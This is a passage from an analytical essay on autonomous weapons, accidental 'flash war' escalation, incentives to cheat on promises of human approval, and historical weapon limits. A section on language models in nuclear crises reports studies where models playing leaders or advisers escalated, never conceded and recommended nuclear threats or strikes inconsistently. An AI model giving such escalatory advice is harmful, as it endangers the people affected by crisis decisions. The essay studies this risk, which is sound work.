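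NTI's *Risky Business*, from a Washington group that works on nuclear dangers, reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster. According to his later article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), leaders who expect to lose a conventional war within hours may respond before anyone has fired, by giving local commanders authority to use nuclear weapons or by planning to launch them as soon as sensors report an attack. These steps can make nuclear war more likely even if the autonomous weapons work perfectly.

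He is also less sure than Altmann and Sauer that armed forces will create the danger. Leaders like to keep control of escalation, and military organisations want weapons that work, so both have reasons to avoid automatic responses that could start a war. He expects the greatest risks from nuclear states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. Instead of a ban, he suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement under which states would share information about the systems they deploy. It would be modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea.

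### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The name "flash war" comes from the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, and $1 trillion of market value had briefly disappeared (Rooney, 2010, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*). Staff at the two federal agencies that regulate shares and futures investigated the crash for almost five months.

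They found that prices were already falling that day because of the debt crisis in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth more than $4 billion. E-Minis are contracts whose value follows an index of large American companies. The program was designed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They soon resold the contracts, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the investment company's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

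One second later, software at the Chicago exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then rose, although the company's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Trading in individual shares was still disrupted because many firms' programs had paused automatically when prices moved too far. With few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

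The crash came from several programs that each did what their owners had designed them to do, at a time when investors were already nervous. Bart Chilton, a futures regulator, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". *The flash crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined individual trades and found that high-frequency traders hadn't changed their trading pattern as prices fell.

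In June 2010 the SEC, the American share regulator, approved new circuit breakers, which are rules that stop trading automatically. If the price of a large company's share moved by 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. Older circuit breakers could halt the whole market, but none came into effect during the crash, according to the SEC (2010). Altmann and Sauer are therefore wrong to credit the authorities' circuit breakers with stopping the crash, because the decisive pause came from the Chicago exchange's own software.

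### No referee, but no millisecond missiles

The Chicago exchange could stop the E-Mini spiral because every order passed through its computers. Two opposing armies have no shared system that could halt their weapons in the same way. Nor could anyone reverse the sinking of a warship with its crew the way the exchanges cancelled trades afterwards.

Each army can still build a circuit breaker into its own weapons, for example by requiring an officer's approval after the tenth automatic shot. This may work better in a battle than in a market. The trading firms that paused their programs in 2010 took away buyers that the market needed, but an army that stops firing gives the enemy's software less to react to. However, the army that pauses is exposed if the attack was real.

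Weapons are also much slower than share orders, so a spiral between trading programs can go through thousands of steps in the time two armies take to go through one or two.

### Sixty exchanges in a minute

A simple model shows how much this matters. Call each automatic attack in reply to the other side's last one an exchange. If each exchange is r times as large as the one before, t seconds pass between exchanges, and people need T seconds to intervene, then

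growth before people can intervene = r^(T ÷ t)

Suppose that each exchange is 1.2 times the last and people can intervene after one minute.

| Time between exchanges | Exchanges in a minute | Growth in violence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 60 | 56,000 times |
| 5 seconds | 12 | 8.9 times |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 3 times |
| 20 seconds | 3 | 1.7 times |
| 1 minute | 1 | 1.2 times |

Officers can stop the fight after the first reply if there is one exchange a minute. If there is one every ten seconds, they find the fighting three times as violent as at the start, which is serious but still a skirmish. Only the top row resembles the disaster that "flash war" suggests.

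The one-minute assumption is optimistic, because an officer has to notice the fight, understand that it began by mistake and reach someone with authority to end it. If this takes ten minutes, one exchange every ten seconds is enough to produce the 56,000-fold increase.

The result also depends heavily on r. If each reply is 0.9 times as large as the last attack, 60 exchanges reduce the violence to 0.2% of its starting level. Restraint on one side can be enough to stop the escalation. If one army's software replies with 1.2 times the force used against it and the other's with 0.8 times, each pair of replies multiplies the violence by 0.96, and after a minute it has fallen by about 70%. A government can therefore programme its weapons to let a mistake die out, but they will also respond too weakly to a real attack.

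Human approval also slows the spiral. If officers on both sides take 15 seconds to approve each reply, there are only four exchanges in the minute and the violence doubles. If only one side keeps the 15-second approval and the other replies automatically after a second, the violence still grows only about fourfold. This fits Altmann and Sauer's view that the mechanism doesn't operate when only one side has autonomous weapons. Most of the danger therefore comes when the second side also gives up human approval.

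Ammunition also limits the growth. If the spiral starts with a single drone and each exchange is a fifth larger than the last, 60 exchanges would use about 280,000 drones. Two forces with 1,000 drones between them in the area would run out during the 30th exchange, half a minute after the start. The exchanges would by then be less than 200 times as large as the first, far below 56,000 times. But a clash of 1,000 drones over a disputed strait could still start a war, particularly if some of them had hit crewed ships.

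### Where decisions set the pace

The time between exchanges is the time to decide plus the time for the weapon to take effect. Removing human approval can cut the decision time to a fraction of a second but doesn't change how long the weapon takes. The danger of accidental escalation is therefore greatest where weapons take effect almost at once.

| Kind of fighting | Time for an attack to take effect | What sets the pace | What ends the growth |
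|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Often seconds or less | Decisions | Access to enemy networks and the supply of prepared attacks |
| Electronic warfare | Almost none | Decisions | The number and power of transmitters |
| Drones 300 metres apart | 12 seconds | Mostly flight, once software decides | Drones in range |
| Drones 3 kilometres apart | 2 minutes | Flight | Drones in range |
| Long-range ballistic missiles | 10 to 30 minutes | Flight | Missiles ready to launch |
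| Cruise missiles 1,000 kilometres away | More than an hour | Flight | Missiles ready to launch |

(The drones fly at 90 kilometres an hour.)

At 300 metres, two swarms can fit five exchanges into a minute, multiplying the violence by about two and a half. Requiring 15 seconds for approval would still more than double the time between exchanges. At three kilometres, the officers step in before the first attack arrives. So drones resemble cyber and electronic warfare in this respect only when the two sides are very close together, as in Altmann and Sauer's scenario.

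Cyber and electronic attacks can escalate fastest, but most of them do less lasting damage than a missile. A jammed radio works again when the jammer stops. The larger danger is that these attacks set off a slower, more destructive conflict. For example, a defensive program might strike back at a network that also carries data from the enemy's nuclear warning system, and the enemy's leaders might take the loss of that data as the start of a nuclear attack.

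If software waits for a long-range missile to land before firing back, officers have about half an hour to think. If it fires as soon as it detects the launch, dozens of missiles can be in the air within seconds, and most missiles can't turn back. The pace of the launches then depends on how fast the software decides, even though the damage comes later.

During the Cold War, that half hour gave people time to catch false alarms. Altmann and Sauer recall that both superpowers received mistaken warnings of nuclear attack, some caused by sunlight reflected off clouds and at least one by a training tape loaded into the warning system. Each time, people checked and held back. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Software's speed would have been no advantage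 to the Soviet Union in that case, because a system authorised to respond directly to the satellites could have launched missiles before anyone caught the error.

### What happened in RAND's wargame

The best-known experiment with automated forces is a wargame that the American research organisation RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). People played countries in a conventional conflict with both crewed and autonomous systems. They could choose how much autonomy to give their machines, and some raised or lowered it to show the other side how determined they were. RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended.

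A government can make a threat more believable by handing the response to a machine, because the enemy can no longer hope that an officer will hesitate, but this also removes the officer who could stop a mistake. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. For example, a ship that turns away may be offering a way out or moving into a better position to fire.

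The wargame is evidence that experienced people can imagine a path to accidental escalation and follow it without meaning to, but it can't show how likely that is. RAND calls its report exploratory, and the game used no real drones, so the machines behaved as the designers and players supposed they would. To estimate how often such escalation would happen, researchers would need many games that were identical except for the autonomy settings.

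### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers can run many more games if language models replace the players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in all. In each turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

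Payne also built accidents into the games by having the program sometimes replace a leader's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that leader learned it was an accident, while the opponent saw an ordinary attack. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a smaller nuclear attack or a final warning, and an accident turned it into all-out war. Accidents did the most harm when the players had already escalated close to all-out war.

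The models rarely backed down. No model used any of the eight options that were concessions during the tournament. When one model made a nuclear threat or attack, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one, although Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular crises, so the crises may explain part of the difference.

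These results show little about the effects of speed, because the models produced about 2,400 words of reasoning per turn and did not have to reply within seconds. The models also played presidents, whereas the software on a cheap drone recognises trucks and does not reason about nuclear strategy. Nearly every game ended with one side winning outright, so the models may have treated the crisis as a contest that somebody had to win. The experiment is more relevant to AI that advises leaders during a crisis, and to whether such advice would help stop escalation that weapons had started.

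AI models give unstable advice about escalation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the countries and the wording, and asked each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, mostly threats, in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

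This benchmark shows that a single run of a crisis game is weak evidence about how a model behaves. A government that tested an AI adviser once and found it cautious might get different advice from the same model an hour later. The benchmark can't show an escalating spiral, because each question was separate and there was no opponent to respond.

The language of the instructions can also affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. The rules favoured a strike, since launching destroyed the opponent and won the game. The models received the same history of the crisis in different languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues.

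Older experiments had broadly similar results to Payne's. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4, ran invented countries. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and nuclear attacks were rare. In a separate wargame of a US-China conflict, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts. This comparison matters because people also escalate by mistake, and an AI adviser is dangerous only to the extent that it does worse than the advisers it replaces.

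### No recorded flash war

Nobody has recorded a flash war, but that is only mildly reassuring because the conditions for one have hardly existed. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, the kind of mistake that could set off escalation, but the aircraft had no software that would automatically fire back. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that researchers still lack the evidence to measure how AI affects stability between nuclear powers.

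The war in Ukraine isn't much of a test either. Both armies use large numbers of drones with AI, but they were already fighting a full-scale war, so a mistaken attack doesn't change much. Their attack drones also look for trucks and soldiers rather than responding automatically to what the enemy's drones do. A tense peacetime border with automated forces on both sides would be a better test, but no government has reason to create one deliberately.

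### The part of the cost that falls on the rival

Accidental escalation reduces the value of full autonomy differently from ordinary errors, because it harms both sides. Suppose a country gains 10 points at its rival's expense by being the only one with automatic responses. If both countries have them, these gains cancel out, but there is a 6% chance of an accidental war in which each country would lose 100 points. Each country's expected loss is therefore 6 points.

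| Who has automatic responses | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | +10 | −10 |
| Both | −6 | −6 |

Once A has automated, B does better by following, because it loses 6 points instead of 10. Both countries then end up worse off than if neither had automated. B's decision creates an expected loss of 12 points, but B counts only its own 6. If it had to bear all 12, it would keep its officers. The risk of accidental war therefore restrains each country less than it should, and it may not restrain A at all while only A has automatic responses.

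The risk of accidental escalation depends more on the situation than on the weapon. For an army that sends drones after supply trucks in the middle of a large war, it is close to zero, because the war can't escalate much further and the trucks don't shoot back automatically. For two nuclear powers whose drones shadow each other's ships during a crisis, a 6% chance of war would outweigh almost any gain in reaction time. A ship's automatic missile defence is somewhere in between. It destroys incoming missiles but doesn't attack whoever launched them, so the enemy's software has much less to respond to, and the ship gets most of the benefit of machine speed with little of the risk.

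## When the advantage is large enough to make secret cheating pay

A government that has promised to keep human approval may still consider breaking the promise secretly. Let b be its gain from removing human approval, e the cost to the state itself of errors and accidental escalation, d the chance of getting caught, and s the cost of getting caught, which might include sanctions, lost allies and a rival that arms faster. The net temptation is

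b − e − d × s

and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is

(b − e) ÷ s

In this table, which uses invented points, errors and escalation cost 2 and getting caught costs 20.

| Gain (b) | Gain after errors and escalation (b − e) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | None |
| 4 | 2 | 10% |
| 17 | 15 | 75% |
| 32 | 30 | No chance is high enough |

If a force's autonomous drones would mostly attack decoys and tractors, it would have little to gain by cheating and would keep its promise to forgo them even without inspectors. Ordinary spying might provide a 10% chance of detecting a cheater, but a 75% chance is much harder to reach. Once the gain from cheating exceeds 20, after subtracting losses from errors and escalation, a state gains by cheating even if it is certain to get caught.

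The gain from cheating includes only uses that a promise forbids. If the promise exempts automatic missile defence, for example, the large advantage that machines have there gives nobody a reason to cheat.

A government deciding whether to cheat also has to consider how likely war is. Suppose full autonomy would be worth 40 points in a war, after allowing for errors and escalation, and getting caught would lose the government 20 points. If the government sees a 5% chance of war, the expected gain from cheating is 2 points, so a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If a crisis raises the chance of war to 40%, the expected gain rises to 16 points, and deterrence requires an 80% chance of detection. A government that easily keeps its promise in quiet years may therefore break it in a crisis, even if the weapons haven't changed.

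But the risk of getting caught grows the longer a state cheats. A 10% chance each year means a 52% chance over seven years.

### Catching a cheat in time

The formula assumes that a state keeps its advantage after getting caught. But a rival that finds out early enough can prepare a response before any fighting starts. *AI Verification* (2021), a CSET report, quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the purpose of checking compliance was to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit.

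If early detection cancels the whole gain, the required chance becomes

(b − e) ÷ (b − e + s)

Deterring cheating then requires a 9% chance of detection for a gain of 2, 43% for a gain of 15, and 60% for a gain of 30, which nothing could deter before. Coe and Vaynman (2019) reach a similar result with a more elaborate model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. If inspectors could see everything and their visits did no other harm, two states could agree to limit a weapon no matter how strong the temptation to cheat. A state that spots cheating at once is no worse off than it would have been without an agreement, and until then both sides save the cost of arming.

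The penalty for getting caught may be lower than governments say. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations or act on them because it wants to protect the arms control process. If a state expects punishment for only half of its detected violations, s falls from 20 to 10 on average. By the first formula, deterring cheating that gains 2 then takes a 20% chance of detection, and even certain detection wouldn't deter cheating that gains 15.

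Detection may also be unlikely. Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026), so their members depend on their own spies and satellites.

Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, are more hopeful. They expect inspections, intelligence and records of attacks to make the risks of cheating outweigh its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits" for every member. This is the net-temptation argument with a small benefit, *b*. It works well for a gain of 2, but a gain of 15 would require far better inspections and records. They partly allow for this in an earlier paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), where they wrote that the measures an agreement needs may depend on the weapon's military significance and on how hard it is to tell forbidden systems from permitted ones.

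*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) proposes secure records that would help prove a person controlled each attack by an armed drone. Such a record might hold the picture the operator saw and the time of the attack command, sealed so that nobody could alter it later. But inspectors could examine the record only after the attack. Their findings could lead to punishment but would come too late to take away the military benefit. A country at peace would also have no attacks to record.

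### When the rival may already have cheated

Governments also cheat out of fear. A state that keeps its promise while its rival secretly breaks it may lose a war, and this loss grows with the advantage too. If q is the chance that the rival has cheated, and l is the loss from being the only one to comply, the net temptation becomes

(1 − q) × b + q × l − e − d × s

The loss is probably larger than the gain, because most governments fear defeat more than they value an easier victory. The next two tables assume that the loss is twice the gain and that the chance of detection is 20%. A country that cheats can expect harm of 2 from errors and escalation plus 20% × 20 = 4 from getting caught, or 6 in total. If both countries cheat, their advantages cancel out and each is left with only the harm. Country A's result comes first in each cell.

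With a small advantage (a gain of 4 and a loss of 8):

| | B keeps the promise | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 0, 0 | −8, −2 |
| **A cheats** | −2, −8 | −6, −6 |

With a large advantage (a gain of 17 and a loss of 34):

| | B keeps the promise | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 0, 0 | −34, +11 |
| **A cheats** | +11, −34 | −6, −6 |

Game theorists call the small-advantage case a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each would rather have the stag than a rabbit, so he leaves only if he expects someone else to leave. In the same way, country A does best by keeping its promise if B does the same, and by cheating if B cheats.

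The large-advantage case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. Trust doesn't help, because A would gain 11 by cheating even if it were certain that B was complying.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used these two games to explain why states that want peace may still arm against each other. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else, and in the stag hunt a little fear may be enough. With a gain of 4, A should cheat only if it thinks B is more likely than not to have cheated already. With a gain of 5 and a loss of 10, A should cheat if it thinks there is just over a 20% chance that B has already cheated. With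 a gain above 6, A should cheat even if it is certain that B has not.

Better detection can turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. If the chance of detection in the large-advantage case rises from 20% to 80%, the payoff from cheating alone falls from +11 to −1. A still needs reassurance about B, because if B cheats, A loses 34 by complying but 18 by cheating too. Jervis expected inspection to help most when each side is willing to cooperate as long as the other does.

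A state can also reduce its own fear of being cheated. Jervis points out that a country that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. In the small-advantage case, suppose A buys enough decoys, jammers and interceptors to cut its loss from 8 to 5 when it keeps its promise and B cheats. A then does better by keeping its promise even if B cheats, because it would lose 6 by cheating too. These purchases don't break any promise about human approval.

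Officials may overlook the best outcome. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but never considered the possibility that neither would. Robert Work's question about how the United States should respond if its rivals "go to Terminators" similarly leaves out the possibility that neither side does.

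### Switching off human approval when war starts

A state that breaks its promise openly faces the political consequences at once, and its rival can start copying it. Secrecy delays both. But secret cheating is useful mainly if there is a war, because a secret weapon can't frighten anybody, and a government that wants the advantage to count in negotiations has to reveal it.

Much of the difference between a fully autonomous drone and one that needs human approval to attack is software. Both can have the same camera, computer and recognition program. The second drone's program waits for an operator's command before attacking, but a programmer can remove that step. A state can therefore keep human approval throughout peacetime and drop it when fighting starts.

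The possibility of switching late makes early cheating less attractive, because cheating early gives only a head start. Suppose a force that switches on the first day of a war gets half of the advantage at once and the rest gradually over 60 days. On average, it gets about 54% of the advantage in a ten-day war and 96% in a year-long war. Cheating in advance would add the remaining 46% in the short war but only 4% in the long one. If the full advantage is worth 40 points in a war and the chance of war is 5%, the expected gain from cheating early is less than 1 point in either case. A 5% chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

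Once fighting begins, though, the gain is no longer multiplied by a small chance of war, and the government can gain nearly all 40 points. Getting caught may also do it less harm, because the enemy is already fighting as hard as it can and only allies and neutral countries can add a penalty. Both governments know this, so each has more reason to suspect that the other has switched. In the stag hunt, that suspicion alone can end compliance.

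In a 2024 interview for the Carnegie Council, Scharre warned that "the guardrails get peeled away" when war creates a sense of urgency. He recalled that the United States declared unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, despite unease about unrestricted submarine warfare after the First World War.

Sceptics of the late switch reply that forces must test and train in the mode they will fight in. The second Patriot accident of 2003 supports them, since an officer let the system fire without meaning to. A force that has never fought without human approval also hasn't worked out how best to do so, and Scharre told 80,000 Hours that in past military revolutions, working out how best to use a technology mattered more than having it first.

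But a country can do much of the preparation without breaking its promise. During exercises, the software can record which targets it would have attacked and when, while officers make the real decisions, and engineers can then compare the two. This would test how well the software recognises targets, but it wouldn't show how hundreds of drones behave when nobody is approving their attacks, or teach commanders when to trust them. Learning those things takes practice without human approval, and foreign satellite photographs of that practice can't show whether people approved the simulated attacks.

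The objection is therefore strongest if a war is likely to be short. In a long war, an army can learn as it fights, as Ukraine's did with new drones.

An attacker has better odds than either calculation suggests, because it knows when the war will start. It can comply for years, then begin training without human approval two months before the invasion. If the annual chance of detection is 10%, the chance of being caught in those two months is less than 2%. A promise to keep human approval is therefore much more useful for reassuring two cautious states than for restraining one that is already planning to attack.

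Some changes leave physical traces, such as the missing modem in later versions of Russia's V2U drone. An agreement could require every armed drone to carry a working radio link, which inspectors could check without reading any software. They would then know that a person could approve an attack, but not whether anyone had.

### Acting on a mistaken estimate

A government acts on the advantage it believes it would gain. If the true gain after errors and escalation is 2 but its generals are convinced that it is 15, deterring them takes a 75% chance of detection instead of 10%. If both countries make this mistake, both may cheat, and each ends up with −6 instead of 0. They might not learn that the advantage was small until they fought, and perhaps not even then, because neither would be fighting an enemy that still required human approval.

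Jervis describes a mistake of this kind before the First World War. Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century had convinced European leaders that attackers had the advantage and that the next war would be short, so when war seemed likely in 1914, they felt strong pressure to strike first. But machine guns and trenches favoured the defender. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to defend their own trenches instead of invading.

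This mistake is hard to avoid with software. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that governments can count a rival's ships and aircraft, but can't easily tell whose swarming algorithm is better without fighting. He also thought countries might be overconfident, since people often overestimate what AI can do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes early "hype periods", when users overestimate a technology, and later "trust gaps", when they underestimate it. A trust gap would help a state keep its promise, because the state would underestimate what it could gain by cheating.

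Exaggerated claims about autonomous weapons weaken a promise to forgo them. When a drone maker tells its own defence ministry that forces requiring human approval are bound to lose, the ministry raises its estimate of what it would gain by cheating. Officials in the rival country hear the same claim and conclude that the ministry has probably started cheating. Jervis advises a state that wants cooperation to understate what it would gain by exploiting the other side. Generals do the opposite when they boast about machine speed to deter an enemy or win a larger budget.

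Modest statements aren't very convincing either, because a state that was cheating would make them too. Public test results would be better evidence. A useful trial would send the same drones and crews against the same mix of vehicles, decoys and jammers, requiring human approval on only half of the sorties. The difference in hits and false attacks would measure the marginal advantage directly. The trial would have to be large, because with hit rates around 50% and 100 sorties in each mode, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 sorties in each mode, the typical gap falls to about 2 points.

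Test results would support the promise only if they showed a small advantage. If the advantage was large, every government would know that its rivals had good reason to cheat. A state might therefore publish reassuring results and hide the rest, so other governments should give more weight to a trial if its organisers agreed, before seeing the results, to publish them. Even an honest trial can't show how the weapons would perform against tricks that an enemy is saving for a war.

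### Inspections that reveal too much

States could try to offset a large temptation to cheat with stricter inspections, but Coe and Vaynman explain why they often don't. An inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side could use the information to attack or to win an arms race. Letting inspectors see more makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

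Suppose inspections become too dangerous for the host once they are thorough enough to give a 40% chance of detection. If a 10% chance is enough to deter cheating, the two sides can agree on inspections that give a chance between 10% and 40%. If deterrence takes 75%, no level of inspection satisfies both of them. A larger military advantage raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, so it can make an agreement impossible even when both governments sincerely want one.

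Coe and Vaynman use the example of Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections Iraq did allow never convinced the world that the programmes had ended for good.

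Autonomous weapons are likely to be very hard to inspect without exposing their weaknesses. According to *AI Verification*, many experts think that inspectors would need full access to a system's software to establish how much of it the AI controls. A rival with that access could work out which painted patterns would make a drone miss a truck, or how to jam its radio. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that nuclear inspectors can measure physical signals, such as the neutrons coming from a warhead, but AI has no equivalent that experts would generally accept.

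CSET's *AI Verification* suggests a narrower check, a verification zone inspection. Inspectors would examine only enough of the software to confirm that AI can't control certain functions, such as the use of force. They might study the part that releases the weapon and confirm that it responds only to an operator's command, without seeing how the drone recognises targets. This would expose much less, but the owner could install different software after the inspectors left.

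Coe and Vaynman suggest other ways to ease the problem. A neutral organisation could carry out the inspections and report only whether a state had complied, if both sides trusted it to keep their secrets. Better sensors could let states check on each other from a distance, as satellites did for missile silos, but this would help less with autonomous weapons because satellites can't read a drone's software.

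### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats the promise as a single decision, but governments deal with each other for decades. Jervis notes that cheating is the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but not in one that goes on indefinitely. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) argues that reciprocity can produce cooperation over repeated rounds, but only if players can tell whether others have cooperated. This is difficult to tell when an army can change its software overnight.

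False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they expose honest states to punishment. A drone that attacks after losing its radio link may look fully autonomous even if an officer chose its target before launch. Suppose a cheating state has a 75% chance of being punished, an honest state has a 15% chance, and punishment does 20 units of harm. Cheating then raises the risk by only 60 percentage points and the expected harm by 12 units, which is too little to deter a state that would gain 15 units by cheating.

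People within a government don't always act together. A defence minister may cheat without telling the president, and an engineer may reveal the cheating to a newspaper. Elections and unrest can also change what leaders want. In her later book, Vaynman argues that this kind of uncertainty can make arms control possible between enemies, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

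The calculation also leaves out any value that human approval has in itself. Some officers and voters would oppose letting machines choose whom to kill even if it won more battles. A government that shares this view would subtract a further amount from b, whether or not anyone finds out.

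## Whether states have kept weapon limits that cost them an advantage

Sceptics of arms control often say that states give up only the weapons they don't need. If they are right, states will keep a commitment to human control only where full autonomy gives them little advantage.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared attempts to limit weapons from ancient times to the present. They argue that states want to limit a weapon when it seems horrible relative to its military value. A weapon may seem horrible because of the wounds it causes, the civilians it kills or the instability it creates. Whether the limit then works depends on how clear the rule is, whether forces can follow it, whether rivals can see violations, and how many countries have to agree. They consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit. Nuclear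 weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, yet states banned gas and kept nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons are decisive. Still, they think states sometimes restrict useful weapons.

### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the old law of the sea, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to warn a merchant ship and get the crew to safety before sinking it. Submarines could hardly do this. They were fragile on the surface and had no room for another ship's crew, and a warning gave up surprise, which was almost their only advantage.

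German submarines mostly obeyed the rule in 1914. Britain had begun arming its merchant ships the year before and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, and in May one of its submarines sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. After American protests, Germany ordered its commanders in August not to sink passenger ships without warning. It alternated between attack and restraint until January 1917, when it dropped all limits, hoping to break the stalemate. The United States declared war in April.

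The net-temptation formula fits this case well. The main drawback of breaking the rule was American hostility, which restrained Germany for more than a year, until its leaders decided the gain was worth it. They overestimated the gain. The naval staff had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. In April 1917 German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons, but Britain organised its ships into convoys and fought on.

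After the war Britain proposed banning submarines, but France and others refused. States instead reaffirmed the old rule in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow it. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on some merchant ships, including any that used their radios when stopped, since a radio call could bring British warships. All sides eventually abandoned the rule, and the United States didn't try to follow it against Japan.

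The military value of breaking the rule, rather than of owning submarines, explains most of this failure. Scharre and Lamberth also blame the rule itself, which allowed some attacks and forbade others, a distinction that the behaviour of merchant ships kept blurring. They suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked better. That seems doubtful for Germany, which had no other good way to cut Britain's supplies.

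A promise to keep human approval is more like the submarine rule than a ban, because it lets an army own the drone but requires a check before attacking. When jamming is light, the check takes away little of the advantage. In the earlier example, where 80 of 100 drones lost their link early, it reduced hits from 55 to 15.

### Poison gas

In 1899 states agreed not to use projectiles that spread poison gas. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry it to enemy trenches. Germany argued that a canister wasn't a projectile. Britain used gas a few months later, and both sides were soon firing it in shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the dead, because it killed few troops who had protective gear.

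The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas, but many states declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used it first. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and used almost none of it in battle. Japan used some against China, which had no gas to reply with. (The restraint applied only to battle. Germany murdered millions of people in the Holocaust, many of them with gas.)

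The low military value of gas explains part of this restraint. Britain's plans to resist a German invasion relied on explosives against troops landing on the beaches and kept gas for captured ports, where the dockworkers would have no masks. Gas still had some use against soldiers with masks, because a mask makes it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. An army that could use gas without being gassed in return would have gained some advantage.

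In the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities with explosives but not with gas, even though civilians had less protection from gas than soldiers did and the Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet had urged air forces to drop it on them. The low value of gas against troops can't explain this restraint, but fear of retaliation can.

The bombing of cities also counts against the claim that military value alone decides whether states keep limits on weapons. Britain and Germany both feared it and at first tried to avoid it. Their restraint collapsed even though bombing did not break civilian morale as its advocates had predicted. On 24 August 1940, German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Germany began the Blitz.

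Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies who can't negotiate need a simple line that both can recognise. "No gas" was such a line. A rule that allowed bombs on a railway yard but not on the houses beside it could be broken by accident, and the other side could mistake the accident for deliberate escalation. Autonomous weapons are closer to bombing than to gas in this respect, because soldiers usually know when they have been gassed, but a drone strike looks much the same whether or not a person approved it.

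Later wars support the explanation that fear of retaliation kept states from using gas, but they don't prove it. Syria's government used gas against its own people, who could not retaliate in kind. They also had no masks, which made gas more useful against them than against a modern army, and the government may have used it for that reason instead.

### Blinding lasers

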